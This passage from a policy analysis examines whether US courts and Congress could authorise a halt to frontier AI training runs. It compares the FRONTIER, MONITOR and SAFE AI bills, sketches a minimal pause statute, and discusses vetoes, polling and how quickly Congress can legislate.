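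Roberts was much less willing to make allowances for emergencies. He quoted Jackson's warning in *Youngstown* that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Truman lost that case during a war. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Supreme Court blocked a national eviction ban and a vaccine-or-test rule for large employers. It allowed a vaccine mandate for health workers, partly because the responsible agency already set safety rules for hospitals. In these cases, whether an agency was doing its usual work seems to have mattered more than how serious the danger was. Halting domestic research would be far from the usual work of officials who enforce sanctions.

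The opinions in the tariff case suggest that few justices would support a domestic halt under IEEPA. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would look for clear authorisation, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson read the act as a law about foreign property. The dissenters might not support a domestic halt either. Kavanaugh stressed that the tariffs did not apply to goods made in America. Thomas thinks Congress can delegate its power over foreign trade to the president, but not its power to regulate trade between the states. He might therefore reject a domestic halt even if a statute clearly left the decision to the president.

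Kagan's and Sotomayor's votes are harder to predict under other statutes. Gorsuch pointed out that both had read the pandemic and student-loan laws broadly in earlier dissents. They might read the Defense Production Act the same way, and because that act does not require a foreign interest in the property, the president would probably have a better chance of winning their votes under it than under IEEPA.

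## Bills in Congress that could authorise a pause

Congress could settle most of the legal doubts about existing powers by passing a statute that explicitly allows an official to stop a training run. In early December 2026, three proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress. Hashim and colleagues call two of them, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, the strongest to date. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how far their powers extend to training.

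| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat); Jay Obernolte (Republican) co-led the July version | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Licensed private organisations | Independent private organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Emergency orders against a named model | Approval before release | Safety standards, emergency orders, limits on the growth of capabilities |
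| Reach over training | Yes, in the July text | None reported | Yes, through limits on growth or on inputs |
| Timing | First rules within 180 days in the July text | Not reported | Emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months |

### The FRONTIER Act

The July version authorises a halt most clearly. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it with two more members from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use of a frontier model". Because the clause covers development, the Secretary could apply it to a training run already under way.

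The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, a crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from human control. "Imminent" means that the risk is "present or impending". Government lawyers could therefore argue that a risk is present today even if the harm is a year away, and the company would reply that Congress meant an emergency.

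An order would take effect as soon as the company received it. It would have to identify the company and the model, set a timeline for compliance and state the conditions for lifting it. It would also cover later models built from the same weights, so a developer could not avoid the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model. Both provisional and final orders could lapse, and courts could set aside, limit or suspend an order under the bill's subsections on court review.

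For a general pause, though, section 8 has serious gaps. The Secretary would need a finding for each developer's model, and a company under an order could apparently start an unrelated run from scratch until officials amended the order. The definition of a frontier model also covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, counting reinforcement learning, so a developer could argue that a run that had reached 6 × 10^25 operations had not yet produced one. The government would answer that the bill elsewhere covers companies that have "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and that a power over development would be of little use if it applied only to finished models. A judge would probably agree, but drafters could remove the doubt by mentioning planned computation in the definition.

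The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a bigger problem, because the regulator could raise it but not lower it as training methods improved. The emergency power would not cover any model trained with less compute than that. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, this includes most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Companies that broke the bill's reporting or auditing rules would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Renting 100,000 chips at the price assumed earlier costs $6 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation would add about a sixth to the cost of a run that size. The regulator would have 180 days to write its first rules, and large developers would have at least a year to publish safety frameworks. The emergency power does not appear to depend on those rules.

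Trahan released a revised version in November without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, although she has said they are still talking. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. This could matter a good deal for a pause, because a company can use AI to build a stronger successor without releasing anything. The revision still contains no binding federal safety standards.

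### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as putting the administration's current practice into law. The requirement would not have applied to the OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach, because that model was unreleased. Schiff does want oversight to start earlier, and in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) he favours independent monitors inside every AI company. Monitors could report a dangerous run, but someone else would still need the power to stop it.

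The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It is not yet a formal bill, but its sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them. Computing power is one such input, so this clause could support a compute limit, perhaps even one low enough to amount to a pause. It could also support a ban on fully automated AI research.

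The draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. Stopping a model could mean shutting down a finished one or halting one still in training. If Congress wants the power to cover both, it should say so in the final text, because the companies' lawyers will argue for the narrower meaning.

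Most of the other provisions, apparently including the growth limits, would start 18 months after enactment, or in July 2028 if the bill became law in January 2027. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer would by then need about a fifteenth of today's computation to build the same model.

The draft provides for civil penalties and makes developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It also requires the government to do its own testing, which the other two bills leave to private organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an earlier blueprint, suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier labs. It also warns that a testing requirement is effective only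 if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

### Kill switches and Anthropic's drafts

A narrower bill from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) connects the bill to the Hugging Face breach. The shutdown power suits a model that is already attacking something, so it would be a weak basis for stopping a training run that has not yet produced a model.

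Anthropic's own proposals also concentrate on release. It wants officials to have the power to block unsafe releases, although the 10^25 FLOP threshold it has recommended since June is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A company's draft bills are worth reading as carefully as its speeches, because a developer can sincerely want slower progress and still prefer a law that leaves it more freedom.

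### The smallest statute that would work

A law that only authorised a temporary pause could be much shorter than any of these bills. It might have seven clauses:

1. The Commerce Secretary may halt large training runs after finding in writing, from tests or incidents involving existing models, that continuing them would create a serious risk of mass casualties, catastrophic cyberattacks or loss of human control. The Secretary must explain why a release hold or closer auditing would not be enough.
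2. The halt applies to every company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. None may take a model's total training computation past a threshold that the Secretary sets, which may not be below 10^25 FLOP. The total includes reinforcement learning and all computation behind the starting weights.
3. The halt ends after 90 days. The Secretary may renew it once, with a new finding. Any further extension needs an act of Congress.
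4. Inspectors may enter data centres, read workload logs and question staff. Cloud companies must report large reservations of chips, and nobody may punish an employee for reporting a violation.
5. A company that knowingly trains above the threshold pays up to 15% of its annual worldwide revenue. A judge may order it to stop at once.
6. Obeying the order, and sharing information through officials to prove compliance, does not violate antitrust law or make a company liable for late deliveries.
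7. Companies may challenge the order only in the federal appeals court in Washington, which must rule within 30 days and may examine classified evidence in private.

The finding and the explicit power to halt training would address objections under the major questions doctrine. The finding would also make officials justify a pause from the start, which the Interior Department failed to do in its first order halting drilling. The spending test comes from the FRONTIER Act, which defines a large developer partly by spending of $1 billion over three years. This test would allow a lower compute threshold without burdening small companies, which was David Sacks's main complaint about the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

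For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum penalty would be $6 billion. In the earlier example, where training through a pause earned a company an extra $2 billion, a fine of that size would deter cheating if the chance of detection was above one in three, so penalties have to be combined with inspection.

Congress could not keep the right to cancel a halt by its own vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let one chamber overturn an executive decision without the president's signature. An automatic expiry avoids this problem, because the halt would end unless officials persuaded Congress to continue it.

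The 30-day deadline for a ruling matters because ordinary litigation could outlast the pause. Companies could still raise First Amendment claims or ask for compensation. The statute would also not specify how to determine when training is safe to resume. The SAFE AI Act tries to address this with safety standards, which is one reason it is longer and would take longer to start.

### Votes, vetoes and lobbyists

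The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again. Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January, which should help. *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants new safety, testing and disclosure rules. Even with a majority, Democrats would need 60 votes to end debate on most Senate bills, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

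Trump's opposition to a slowdown makes a veto likely. Congress overrode only one of his ten first-term vetoes, on the annual defence bill, which many Republicans did not want to lose. A pause power would have a better chance if it were attached to such a bill. Even then, an override might achieve little, because all these proposals give the decision to officials who work for the president, and a Commerce Secretary would not make the finding if the president opposed a pause.

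Even if Congress wrote a halt directly into a statute, with no finding required, a reluctant president could decline to prosecute violations. Something similar happened with the 2024 law against TikTok, which banned the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, but Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it and repeatedly extended the delay. A pause law would therefore be most useful if the president changed his mind, or to his successor.

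Some Republicans already support parts of the idea. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee responsible for much technology law, favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue". They say a reported Senate bill from the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar is apparently a long way from a deal. A Republican can much more easily support shutting down a rogue model than halting American training while Chinese companies continue.

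Whether to override state law has been another obstacle. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages that would have overridden many state AI rules. That draft was "a giveaway to the AI industry", according to a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance as written because it displaced so much state law. The July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on fewer subjects, including audits and incident reports, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws. That may win Democratic votes, but it gives companies that wanted one national rule less reason to lobby for the bills.

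A bill creating a pause power could avoid the argument over state law by leaving those laws alone, but political spending would be harder to avoid. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, supports candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Hashim and colleagues expect AI-related spending in the 2028 elections to far exceed 2026 levels.

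### What the polls measure

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A poll by Transformer, the publication Hashim edits, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

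These results make it safer for a politician to vote for regulation, but they are weak evidence that people support a halt. AP-NORC asked about how fast AI is moving, and Quinnipiac asked about its danger. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may only want better testing, and someone who worries about human survival may still fear a Chinese lead more. A better poll would describe a 90-day halt, mention its cost and the risk of losing ground to China, and ask whether people still wanted it. Voters also weigh their concern about AI against prices, jobs and health care.

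### Whether legislation has to take years

Congress is usually slow, and people who prefer executive action often assume it is too slow for AI, but it has passed major laws very quickly.

| Law | Time to become law |
|---|---|
| Emergency Banking Act, 1933 | The day Congress received it |
| Authorization for Use of Military Force, 2001 | 7 days after the September 11 attacks |
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | 45 days after the attacks |
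| Bank rescue, 2008 | 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed |
| CARES Act, 2020 | 14 days after President Trump declared an emergency over Covid-19 |
| Law preventing a rail strike, 2022 | 4 days after President Biden asked for it |
| TikTok law, 2024 | 50 days after its introduction |

Most of these laws followed an undeniable event, and each had the support of the sitting president. Several were also passed under time pressure, such as a strike date or a collapsing market. Congress mostly gave the government money or powers to use against enemies. The rail law bound private parties, but it kept an industry running. The TikTok law is the closest to an AI pause because it threatened to close a popular product, though that product had a Chinese owner. None of these laws stopped a leading American industry against the president's wishes.

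AI has had no comparable event. The Hugging Face breach alarmed specialists but did little damage and was invisible to most people. Lawmakers still drafted legislation quickly. Seven weeks passed between the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act and the introduction of the FRONTIER Act, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. In August, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act wanted to add rules on containing models and hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

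The bills then stalled. Eleven AI bills got through committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if nobody objects, but a single senator can block this, as one did with an AI bill on 29 September. Finding leaders willing to hold a vote has therefore taken longer than drafting the legislation.

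A serious AI disaster could change that within days, particularly if the president asked for a law. Congress would then probably pass whatever text was ready. In 2008, the Treasury's first request for $700 billion was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing its decisions. Congress added oversight and court review, but the House still voted the bill down once before passing it. Lawmakers who want a pause power that has a time limit and can be challenged in court would do better to agree on the wording before a disaster.
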